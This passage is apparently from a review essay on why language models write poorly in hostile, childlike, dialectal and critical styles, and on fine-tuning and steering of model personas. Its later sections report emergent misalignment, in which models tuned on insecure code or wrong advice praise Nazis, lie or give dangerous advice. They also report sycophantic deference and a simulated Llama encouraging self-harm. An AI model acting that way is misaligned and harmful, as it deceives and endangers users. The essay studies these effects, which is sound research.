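An assistant asked for a nasty reply to the forum post about the high street may write a mild one. Perhaps it can't write anything nastier, perhaps post-training has taught it not to, or perhaps the request was too vague. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing prompts and models. If adding real examples to the prompt fixes the reply, the original prompt was the problem. If no prompt works but the base version of the same model writes convincing insults, post-training is the likely cause. If the base model fails too, it probably never learned the style. Few of the studies below make all these comparisons, so the causes they suggest are often less certain than the failures they report.

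### Villains

Fiction is a good way to test whether a model will write cruelly, because the user has asked for cruelty and nobody gets hurt. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had 18 models play fictional characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro had sorted the characters into four moral levels, and the test included 200 from each.

| Level | Kind of character | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
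| 2 | Well-meaning people with flaws | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists, who put themselves first but aren't necessarily malevolent | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, who set out to harm others, such as King Joffrey in George R. R. Martin's novels | 2.62 |

The prompt called the model an expert actor and supplied the character's profile and a scene. Other language models then listed every place where the character acted out of keeping with the profile and gave each lapse a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

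$$S = 5 - 0.5\,D - 0.1\,D_m + 0.15\,T$$

where D is the sum of the severities, D_m is the worst single one, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with lapses of severity 3 and 2 over six turns scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

Scores fall at every level, but mostly between well-meaning characters and egoists, so the models have trouble with ordinary selfishness as well as malice. The whole gap of 0.59 is modest, roughly the deduction for one extra lapse of the lowest severity. Because scores include a bonus for turns, a villain with the same lapses as a paragon but four fewer turns would score 0.6 lower, about as much as the whole gap.

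Rarity in the training text probably doesn't explain the low scores, if the full collection of characters is representative of fiction in general. Villains made up only 2.6% of the collection, but egoists were more common than paragons (27.5% against 23.6%) and still scored much worse.

Yi and colleagues describe a scene in which a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a rival king's tower. GLM-4.6, which had the best villain score, wrote a battle of wits with veiled provocations. Claude Opus 4.1, in its reasoning mode, had the queen shout insults and the king threaten to send her back "in pieces". The raters took 8 points off GLM-4.6's version and 16 off Claude's.

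In this scene, Claude's version lacked deceit and was more openly aggressive than the characters called for. That aggression doesn't fit the simple idea that post-training makes models too polite. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than general aggression. But scheming may also be harder to write than a threat. A threat needs only one angry sentence, while a manipulator needs a goal, a guess about what the other person knows, and a lie that holds up over several turns.

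The scores for individual traits don't settle which explanation is right. Among villains, the models lost the most points on characters described as hypocritical, deceitful or selfish, as both explanations predict. They did much better with Francis Begbie, the openly menacing brawler in *Trainspotting*. However, they lost more points on average with loyal paragons than with cruel villains (3.43 against 3.33), and there is no obvious reason why safety training would discourage loyalty.

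Yi and colleagues also argue that models with strong safety training do worst. The Claude models came between 10th and 16th of the 18 on villains, despite ranking near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max came last. The study didn't measure how much safety training each model had received, so the argument relies on the models' reputations for safety. It also didn't test base models, which would have been the most direct check. The raters were language models, and a model that can't write a subtle manipulator may also fail to recognise one.

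Assistants could produce simple insults much earlier. Deshpande and colleagues, in *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), found that ChatGPT in the role of Julius Caesar would call the people of a country lazy and corrupt, and declare that he "would not waste a single denarius" on going there. This hostility is theatrical, and a reader would learn little from it about how people insult each other online.

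### Hostility on social media

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues tested how well language models imitate real users. Nine openly available models, most of them small, wrote one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and a Reddit politics forum, each in the style of a particular user. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from human ones. The classifier would be right 50% of the time if the imitations were perfect. It was right at least 85% of the time when the models had only a description of the user.

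A second classifier used interpretable features, such as word length and emoji counts. A toxicity score was among its most useful features for nearly every model on all three platforms. Model and human replies also differed in words for affection, optimism and positive emotion, and on Reddit in words for aggression and power. A feature's usefulness doesn't show whether models or people have more of it, but a later paper by some of the same researchers cites this work as showing that models use considerably less toxic language than people.

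Giving a model ten of the user's own replies lowered the first classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. The description of the user made little difference. With the best set-up, hashtags and emoji mostly stopped distinguishing the models' writing from people's, but toxicity became a more important clue on X and Reddit. Importance is relative, so toxicity may have gained importance only because other differences had shrunk. Even so, samples seem to correct a model's formatting more easily than its toxicity.

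Pagan and colleagues also had each model write 20 replies and kept the one that looked most human to a classifier. This typically lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, but never to 50%. The most human-looking reply was also the closest in meaning to what the user had written only 5 to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

Base models were generally the hardest to detect, which suggests that post-training causes part of the problem. But it can't be the whole cause, because the classifier still identified most base-model replies correctly. Larger models weren't harder to detect than smaller ones.

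People are much worse than classifiers at identifying such text. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 participants real Reddit discussions beside discussions that models had written about the same posts. Participants picked the real one 61% of the time overall, 66% against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama 3 70B. The models received a short prompt with no personas or samples.

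The researchers then looked at how the 58 most successful participants explained their success. About half mentioned tone, saying the models lacked sarcasm, irony or humour. About a fifth said the models had no personality or agreed too much with other users, and 14% said they were too polite. People don't always know what guided their choices, but these explanations fit the classifier's results. They also suggest that the models' writing lacks hostility partly because it lacks wit. For example, the hostile reply about the high street depends on mock praise, which a model could remove while keeping the disagreement.

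*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, reports that simulated social media discussions, in which models talk only to each other, often drift towards consensus, and attributes most of this to post-training. But *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined Chirper.ai, a social network on which every user is a language model with a written backstory, and found that 31% of these users had posted something toxic at least once. This is evidence that models can produce toxic posts, but little evidence of how often they do. If each user had posted 100 times, one toxic post in 270 would be enough to produce that figure. Hostile people can also draw hostility out of a model. *@GrokSet* (2026) found that the chatbot Grok occasionally copied the tone of users who swore at it in public.

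### Children and pupils

A model has to add something to its usual style to imitate a hostile writer, but it has to leave out most of what it learned in training to imitate a child. Leaving out capital letters is easy enough, but a convincing imitation of a seven-year-old must also leave out observations that the model would normally include and the child would miss.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play 1,296 children aged one to six. The simulated children were given false-belief tasks, in which, typically, somebody moves an object while its owner is away and the child has to say where the owner will look for it. Young children often name the new place because they know the object is there. Both models gave more correct answers and used more complex language as the simulated age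 rose. This shows that they can perform below their full ability to some degree, but not that they match real children of each age, because the same trend would appear if a model wrote every child as though it were two years older. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title about conversations between children and adults.

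A stricter test is whether a simulated pupil can keep making a mistake. Suppose a pupil works out 82 − 25 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and gets 63. A teacher who explains borrowing might change the pupil's mind. A teacher who explains something irrelevant, or only says "try again", should usually have less effect. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) compared these kinds of feedback across seven models. They measured

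$$\mathrm{SFS}=F_T-\tfrac{1}{2}(F_M+F_G)$$

where F is the share of cases in which the simulated pupil switches to the correct answer. T stands for feedback that addresses the real misconception, M for feedback about a different one, and G for a bare statement that the answer is wrong. A pupil who changed only when the explanation was relevant would score close to 1.

On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched to the right answer 96% of the time after relevant feedback, 94% after irrelevant feedback and 93% after being told only that it was wrong. Its score was 0.02. The much weaker Llama 3.1 8B did so 73%, 68% and 59% of the time, and its score was 0.09. Telling the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference.

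Do and colleagues tested whether the models gave up the pupil's wrong answer because they hadn't been given the misconception behind it. They first asked the models to explain the pupil's reasoning. Several of the stronger models gave a coherent explanation that matched the misconception, then abandoned it as soon as the teacher objected.

The test did not include real children for comparison. Some of them would also find their mistake after a simple "try again", though it seems unlikely that more than nine in ten would. The right score for a human class is unknown, but probably well below 1.

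*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied longer conversations, in which teachers practised on simulated primary-school pupils. Each pupil had a written profile of what the child knew and misunderstood. Knowledge beyond the profile accounted for 37%, 67% and 55% of the breaches of character in the three teaching scenarios. The study used only transcripts that contained a breach, so these figures don't show how often simulated pupils break character.

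They then tested models on teachers' questions that had led to such a breach. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, which simulated the original pupils, broke the profile again.

| How the model received the question | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | 62% | 22% |
| With the original conversation in the system prompt | 90% | 47% |
| After the original conversation, turn by turn | 88% | 37% |
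| After a new conversation containing its own replies | 70% | 33% |

Conversation seems to make leaks more likely, but the way the cases were selected exaggerates the effect. Each case was included because the model had failed in that conversation, so replaying it should give a high leak rate even if conversation in general did not make leaks more likely. The last row is a fairer comparison, and its rates are only 8 and 12 points higher than for the question alone.

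Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally leaked less, while Do and colleagues found that such models were worse at keeping a misconception. The prompts may explain the difference, because a capable model can follow the instructions in a detailed profile but may treat a bare wrong answer as a problem to solve. Extra reasoning didn't help in either study. GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more in conversation when it reasoned at length, and a reasoning version of Qwen3 corrected its mistakes at least as readily as the ordinary version. Reasoning also didn't improve the villains in Yi and colleagues' study.

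### Language learners and dialects

A model that is still learning English can make a learner's mistakes without imitating them. *Dango* (2026) describes a model trained on a single language before English. Its early English leaves out articles and contains unnatural phrases, as human learners' English does, and these errors disappear with more training. A large assistant is past this stage and has to imitate the errors. In *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?* (2025), models did so to varying degrees when the prompt gave facts about the speaker's native language. The study therefore tested whether models could apply a description, which is easier than knowing without being told how a Japanese speaker's English differs from a Thai speaker's.

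Dialects differ from unskilled writing because their speakers are following rules, not making mistakes. Models can still caricature a dialect by overusing its best-known features. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared 272 interviews of African American speakers with interviews that three models invented. The table gives occurrences per 10,000 sentences.

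| Feature | Speakers | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |
| Multiple negatives, as in "I don't never have no problems" | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| "Done" for completed actions, as in "I done lost my wallet" | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |

Gemma and Llama used "ain't" two to three times as often as the speakers did but used the other two constructions less than half as often, roughly as one would expect from someone who knew the dialect from films. GPT-4o mini avoided all three constructions.

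The prompt for these interviews asked for an African American person from a particular city who spoke naturally. It didn't mention the dialect, so GPT-4o mini may have been able to write it but not been asked to. When Dunlap and McCoy requested tweets in the dialect by name, Gemma used "done" almost exactly as often as people did and came fairly close on habitual "be", as in "He be doing too much", but it left out "is" and "are" much less often.

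The counts of left-out verbs are uncertain, even though the program that made them agreed with hand labels on 96% of sentences. It found left-out verbs in only about 3.5% of the speakers' sentences, so in a typical sample, a program that never found any would have agreed with the labels about as often.

The invented interviews were also stereotyped in content. In the samples that Dunlap and McCoy read, the speakers often came from single-parent homes and violent neighbourhoods, and escaped through basketball or the army. The prompt specified only race, gender and city, and the models supplied a life story to match, which is the drawback of selecting a style through a persona.

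Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, even though one of their models was again GPT-4o mini. They gave each model two to five real samples of African American English and the opening of a real text to continue. The 228 Black American raters found the continuations about as authentic as the human originals and didn't consider them mocking or offensive.

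The better prompts probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. The studies also used different measures, and a rater who reads one short continuation can't notice that "ain't" is three times too common over thousands of sentences. These models can write short passages that speakers accept, but they may still use features of the dialect in the wrong proportions over a long text. In a separate survey by Sandoval and colleagues, Black Americans tended to prefer standard English to the dialect in formal settings and liked having the choice elsewhere.

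### Criticism and the tendency to agree

A model can copy the recognisable tone of critical writing without criticising anything. An assistant might answer the forum post like this (the reply is invented): "You raise an important point, but correlation does not imply causation, and many factors could be at play." This sounds careful, but it would fit under almost any post on the forum. In the opening example, the careful reply's question about how many shops closed in the year before the ban makes sense only as an answer to this post. A crude test of substance is whether a criticism still fits when it is moved to a different argument, but most measures of style can't detect even that. A model's peer review could match human reviews in length, readability and vocabulary and still not mention the error that invalidates the paper.

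The pupil experiments come closer, because Do and colleagues sorted replies by how the pupil handled the teacher's point. A pupil who keeps the answer 63 might ask why you can't subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Do and colleagues call this constructive pushback and distinguish it from repeating that the answer is 63. Likewise, a pupil who gives in may explain the correction or just say "you're right".

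Before any extra training, the model the researchers examined most closely conceded with an explanation in most replies and rarely conceded without one. The researchers call the general pattern sycophantic, but the model seems to have solved the problem again and found the right answer, which isn't flattery. Their experiment can't fully separate deference from knowledge, because the teacher was always right that the answer was wrong. Having the teacher reject a correct answer would separate them, since only a deferential model would give it up.

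Models can write disagreement when instructed to. Do and colleagues had GPT-4o mini create training examples, telling it which reactions were acceptable for each kind of feedback, including resisting irrelevant feedback. An automatic check discarded only 0.2% of the examples for arithmetic problems and 15% for a set of real exam questions, though GPT-4o mini also did the checking and may have missed some failures. But training on the examples raised a small Qwen model's score by 0.56 on arithmetic and 0.25 on the exam questions. The model also pushed back more often against irrelevant feedback, so its earlier readiness to give in was not fixed.

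Defending a mistake that someone else has supplied is easier than finding one. A critic has to work out which premise is weak, and sometimes has to admit that the other person has answered the objection. A model's tendency to agree interferes with both. It makes the model less likely to object, and it makes a later concession uninformative, because the model might have conceded to any reply. Readers in the Reddit experiment complained of two related habits, excessive agreement and neutral stances on controversial questions.

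Researchers could adapt the pupils' score to measure this. They would give a model an argument with a known flaw, let it object, and then reply with a sound rebuttal, an irrelevant one or just "you're wrong". The score would be the rate of conceding to the sound rebuttal minus the average rate for the other two. A model that conceded 90% of the time regardless of the reply would score zero, as would one that never conceded. Experienced human reviewers would need to take the same test, because people also concede to confident but unsound replies and keep defending bad objections.

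### Which failures have which cause

Post-training is the best-supported explanation for why models' writing lacks everyday hostility. Abuse is common in ordinary web text, base models imitate quarrelsome users better than tuned ones do, and adding text from 4chan to the training data made untreated models more toxic. The case is weaker for scheming villains, because these experiments didn't compare base and tuned versions, and the models readily wrote threats. If models struggle with schemers because they plan poorly, better models should write them better without any change in safety training, but they may not if the difficulty comes from training against deceit.

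Language models imitate children poorly because they show too much skill, whereas most weak imitations show too little. Pretraining gives the model knowledge that a child lacks, and post-training rewards correct answers. Clear profiles and special training both help, which suggests that developers could build convincing simulated pupils if they wanted to. An illiterate adult would be harder to simulate, because the training text contains so little to imitate.

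A shortage of text probably matters for dialects as well. African American English, for example, seems to have been very scarce in C4. But real samples improved the results so much that the prompt usually seems to be the problem, at least for short passages.

Critical writing depends more on skill than the other difficult styles do, because changing the tone doesn't help a model find flaws. It is also the only one of these styles that longer reasoning should improve. Whether the model then mentions a flaw, and maintains the criticism when the author objects, depends more on post-training than on skill.

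## Fine-tuning experiments and measurements inside the model

Developers fine-tune an assistant by training it further on a fairly small set of examples. This can change how it writes about subjects that none of the examples mention. To find out whether a voice that appears after fine-tuning is new, researchers compare the model's internal values before and after.

Bayes' rule suggests why a style might spread. Suppose a developer trains a careful assistant on 6,000 replies about shops, all typed like "idk shops are closing everywhere tho??". Write s for a guess about the writer and D for the training examples, each consisting of a prompt x and a reply y. Then

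$$p(s\mid D)\propto p(s)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,s)$$

The writer might type carelessly about everything, or only about shops. Both guesses fit the training replies equally well, so fine-tuning doesn't change their relative probability from pretraining. That probability favors the first guess, because plenty of people type carelessly about everything and hardly anybody does so only about shops. The assistant should therefore become careless about recipes and tax law too, unless the training set also includes careful replies on those subjects.

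### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers included no warning about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in conversations unrelated to programming, the tuned model praised Nazis, lied in answer to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

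Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% misalignment rate comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Even 20% is much less than the formula predicts. If each of the 6,000 answers were 1% more likely to come from a malicious programmer than a well-meaning one, the odds of malice would rise by a factor of about 10²⁶. A malicious person would answer many questions harmlessly, but probably not 94% of questions designed to bring out malice. As with prompts, Bayes' rule seems to predict the direction of the change much better than its size.

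Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it openly and give a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither control set made the model broadly hostile.

The control with explicit requests is more informative because that model was trained on exactly the same code. If training on insecure code were harmful regardless of context, both models should have become hostile. The persona selection model can explain why only one did. A helpful programmer will write insecure code as an example for a teacher, but only a careless or malicious one would slip a security hole into code for somebody who wanted it to work.

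Dubiński and colleagues later found that this control could also produce misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 trained on the explicitly requested code gave almost none in response to ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the same questions included a remark about preparing materials for a class. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, and GPT-4o trained on the requested code reached only 0.3%. So, at least in GPT-4.1, the explicit request limited misaligned answers to prompts resembling the training data but did not eliminate them.

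Training on recipes gave a similar result. A fifth of the training examples were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary dishes without fish. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip and to none from a user bored on a road trip, so a developer who tested only the road trip would have missed the problem.

Emergent misalignment is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned both times, and they were among the largest. The DeepSeek model trained on secure code completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code described confronting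 the person with a gun.

The hostility also appeared late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task after 8 of about 40 training steps, or roughly 1,000 examples, with no significant rise in misalignment, though a rise too small for the test to detect could have begun by then. The model could evidently learn most of the task without much hostility, and Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training sooner.

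Misalignment concerns what a model says more than how it says it, but content and style seem to change together. Schreiber and Goldstein report that when Arnold and Lörch studied a model that became misaligned, they found that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in its behaviour. Alignment also declined last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked.

### Old bird names

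Betley and colleagues later found a harmless version of the same effect. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use. The model then adopted a nineteenth-century persona on other subjects. For example, Marks and colleagues note that it said the United States had 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889, but there were 26 in 1838. The model had apparently learned a general impression of the nineteenth century rather than the book's date.

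The effect was much weaker in open models until Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a way to strengthen it. They began each request for a bird name with a user's name. When the user was Michael, the answer was an obsolete bird name, and when the user was James or Alice, it was a current one from the same book. They then asked general questions and had another model judge whether the replies sounded like nineteenth-century writing.

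After training on 600 of Michael's examples alone, Qwen3-8B used the old-fashioned persona in 8.1% of its replies to Michael. When the training set also included 20,000 ordinary examples with current names, that rose to 71.9%, and the model rarely used the persona with anyone else.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, and a simplified version is enough to show the idea. Let b be 1 if a prompt asks for a bird and 0 otherwise, let m be 1 if it mentions Michael and 0 otherwise, and let the strength of the persona be

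$$T=w_b\,b+w_m\,m$$

In Michael's examples, b and m are both 1, so training determines only the sum of the two weights. Clarke and colleagues argue that training then tends to put most of the weight on the bird question. The examples with current names have b = 1, m = 0 and no persona, which pushes the weight on the bird question towards zero, so the weight on Michael's name has to produce the whole persona. A test prompt such as "Tell me a short story" has b = 0, so only the weight on Michael's name matters.

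Whether a style spreads therefore depends on the contrasts in the whole training set. Someone who tested the 600 old-fashioned examples by training on them alone would have concluded that they had almost no effect.

### Training on one author's books

The spread of a style can be useful when the user wants a particular voice. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on a much harder task than imitating a blogger. The task was to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 prize-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The models competed against 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes.

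In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief as the writers, with 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the style and an outline of the content. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the copy to turn the descriptions back into the excerpts. They excluded the passages the test was based on from the training data.

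The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. In one set of comparisons, they chose the passage that was better written. In the other, they also saw the real author's passage and chose which of the two was closer to it in style. The writers never judged their own work.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. After fine-tuning, the ratio for style among the writers was 8.16, but this doesn't mean that they chose the machine's passage eight times as often. If p is the probability of choosing the machine, the ratio compares the odds for the machine with the odds for the human:

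$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2}$$

The table gives the probability p of choosing the machine's passage. A ratio of 8.16 corresponds to p = 0.74, so the writers chose the machine's passage about three times as often as the other one. The figures for prompting come from applying this formula to the published ratios.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
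|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer in style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning completely changed the writers' preference on style but only modestly changed their preference on quality. The general readers had no preference on style before fine-tuning, and they agreed with each other very little throughout, so they may not all have been judging the same thing.

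The prompting column also covers more models and authors (three models and 50 authors) than the fine-tuning column (GPT-4o and 30 authors). But for the 30 authors who appear in both, the machine's share of votes rose by a median of 34 percentage points on style and 13 on quality, so the choice of authors can't explain the improvement.

The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the human ones. Each fine-tuned model contributed one passage, so 3% is probably one passage out of 30. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that clichés explained part of the writers' dislike of detectable text before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterwards. Fine-tuning apparently removed many of the assistant's habits and added some of the author's.

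Readers preferred the machine's imitation of Atwood to a talented stranger's, which doesn't show that they would prefer it to Atwood's own writing. The passages were also only 450 words long, so readers had little time to tire of the imitation. The study is still the best evidence that a model can write in styles beyond an assistant's default voice, because fine-tuning succeeded where giving the model twenty excerpts and a careful description failed.

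Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating a novel's worth of text cost a median of $81. At the prices that Chakrabarty and colleagues give, that pays for training on about 3 million tokens, or half a millionth of the text used to pretrain the largest Olmo 3 model. The amount of training text also had no clear relationship with success. If the model had been learning each voice from scratch, we would expect it to do better with authors who had more books.

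But GPT-4o's pretraining data probably included most of these authors' books, or reviews, extracts and imitations of them. Repeating the experiment with good unpublished writers would show whether fine-tuning can teach a new voice as easily as it seems to recover one learned in pretraining.

### How researchers find an activation direction

Most large language models are a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of thousands of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. If a trait such as rudeness corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, researchers can look for that direction by comparing the residual stream on rude and polite text.

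They begin with pairs of opposite instructions. *Steering at the Source* (2026) prints some for the trait "evil". In one pair, the system prompt tells the model to "Show malice in your answers", and its counterpart asks for ethical and helpful ones. The model answers the same questions under both instructions, and a judge model discards any answer that is incoherent or doesn't show the requested trait. The researchers average the residual stream over the remaining answers of each kind, written h̄⁺ and h̄⁻, and subtract:

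$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$$

The subject matter is much the same on both sides, so it should mostly cancel out and leave the trait. To test the direction, they steer the model with it on new, neutral questions:

$$h\leftarrow h+c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here μ is the typical length of h at that layer, so c = 0.1 adds a vector one tenth that long. If the direction governs the trait, adding it should produce the trait without any instruction, and a negative c should reduce it. A random vector of the same length serves as a control, because any large enough addition will change the model's behavior somehow.

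Chen and colleagues introduced this version of the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), with vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the vectors also predicted and controlled the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. System prompts, sample conversations and training can all move a model along the same vector, which Marks and colleagues consider important because it supports the idea that fine-tuning works much as a prompt does.

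*Where is the Mind?* gives a more mechanical reason why narrow training could have broad effects. Fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector to the residual stream, and if that vector is a multiple of the evil vector, fine-tuning is the same operation as steering. One shift of this kind may raise the probability of every bad answer in the training set, and it could be easier to learn than a separate rule for each type of security hole. The shift also stays in place for unrelated requests, such as when the user asks for a recipe.

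*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) supports part of this account with an experiment. The researchers first trained a model so that its persona under a particular system prompt became more like its default persona, as measured by the distance between their vectors. When they then taught the model a new behaviour under that system prompt, the behaviour spread more widely.

Steering often has only a modest effect. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, the standard evil vector raised the average evil score from about 2 to 14 on a 100-point scale. Some answers became thoroughly nasty, while many hardly changed. In the same study, supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of the impoliteness vector, while the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell only in the later preference training. Impoliteness is the most purely stylistic of these traits, and the polite sample answers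 used in supervised fine-tuning directly contradict it.

A successful steering test also doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction tested. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. In Gemma, the best of these reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a vector made for that purpose, and in Qwen 98% as much. The role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the purpose-made one, so steering in at least two directions reduced sycophancy. The paper notes that different directions needn't mean different mechanisms.

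### The toxic persona

Persona vectors require researchers to decide in advance which trait to look for. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a method that can also find traits they hadn't thought to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a sum of a few features from a long list. Their list for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features, each with its own direction.

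They first showed that bad code isn't needed for emergent misalignment. GPT-4o also became misaligned after training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance or several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment, even though a reward provides far less information about the desired persona than a set of sample answers does. Some of these models referred to having a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

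Wang and colleagues ran the same prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and listed the 1,000 internal features whose activity had increased most. They then steered with each feature and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding the strongest, which they named the toxic persona, made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed much of their misalignment.

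Removing the feature also repairs a model trained on bad advice, which suggests that the training worked partly through that feature. This is better evidence than the effect of adding the feature, because a search of 1,000 features for ones that cause bad behaviour will probably find some, whether or not fine-tuning used them.

In ordinary pretraining text, the toxic persona feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other nine features concern style in a narrower sense, including those for sarcastic advice, satire, sarcasm in fiction, understatement and scathing reviews. Models trained on absurdly wrong advice had more activity in the feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more satirical answers. A model that tells a patient never to see a doctor may have processed its training examples as jokes.

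Wang and colleagues could also undo the effect quickly. About 120 examples of secure code lowered the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar number of examples of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. Some of the other bad behaviours they measured didn't fully return to normal. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 ordinary helpful answers, and it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt asked for a reply formatted like code, about ten times the rate without that request.

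### The Assistant Axis

The toxic persona is one of many characters that a model can represent. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to map a large number of these characters and locate the ordinary assistant among them. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and hive mind. Each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. The researchers then averaged the model's internal values over the in-character answers to get a vector for each role.

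They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the leading direction had roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end, and bard, ghost and trickster at the other. The default assistant was almost at the professional end of this direction, and near the middle of the other leading directions.

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more simply, as the average for the default assistant minus the average for all the fully played roles. Traits near the end of the axis farthest from the assistant include "dramatic", "subversive" and "enigmatic". In a separate comparison, the traits least like Llama's default assistant were edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic and flippant. The hostile reply about the high street would need most of these five traits. The comparison also fits the complaint by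 readers in the Reddit experiment that models lacked sarcasm.

Pushing a model away from the assistant end of the axis made it more likely to take on whatever character the prompt described. Its replies would include a human name and claims of years of professional experience. A stronger push often produced mystical, theatrical prose regardless of the question. The axis is therefore a poor tool for producing plain, careless forum writing.

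The axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma and found nearly identical leading directions. However, they measured the base model's internal values on answers written by the instruction-tuned version, so the result shows that the base model already distinguishes these voices when it processes them, but is weaker evidence about what it would write itself. They also found that steering base models towards the assistant's end of the axis favoured helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches.

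A conversation can also move a model along the axis without anyone steering it. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the team simulated thousands of conversations with the three models. The models stayed close to the assistant during coding, but drifted steadily away in therapy-like conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in philosophical ones that pressed them about their own nature. In one simulated conversation, Llama took on the role of a distressed user's romantic partner and eventually encouraged the user's thoughts of self-harm.

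Requests for a particular authorial voice also caused drift. In one example, the user complained that a draft was "Too clean, sounds like a tweet" and asked for something more personal. People who ask for less standard prose may therefore be moving the model away from the character that developers trained to be safe.

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues limit how far the residual stream can move along the axis. If a is a vector of length 1 pointing towards the assistant, and τ is the edge of the normal range, the rule is

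$$h\leftarrow h+\max(0,\ \tau-h\cdot a)\,a$$

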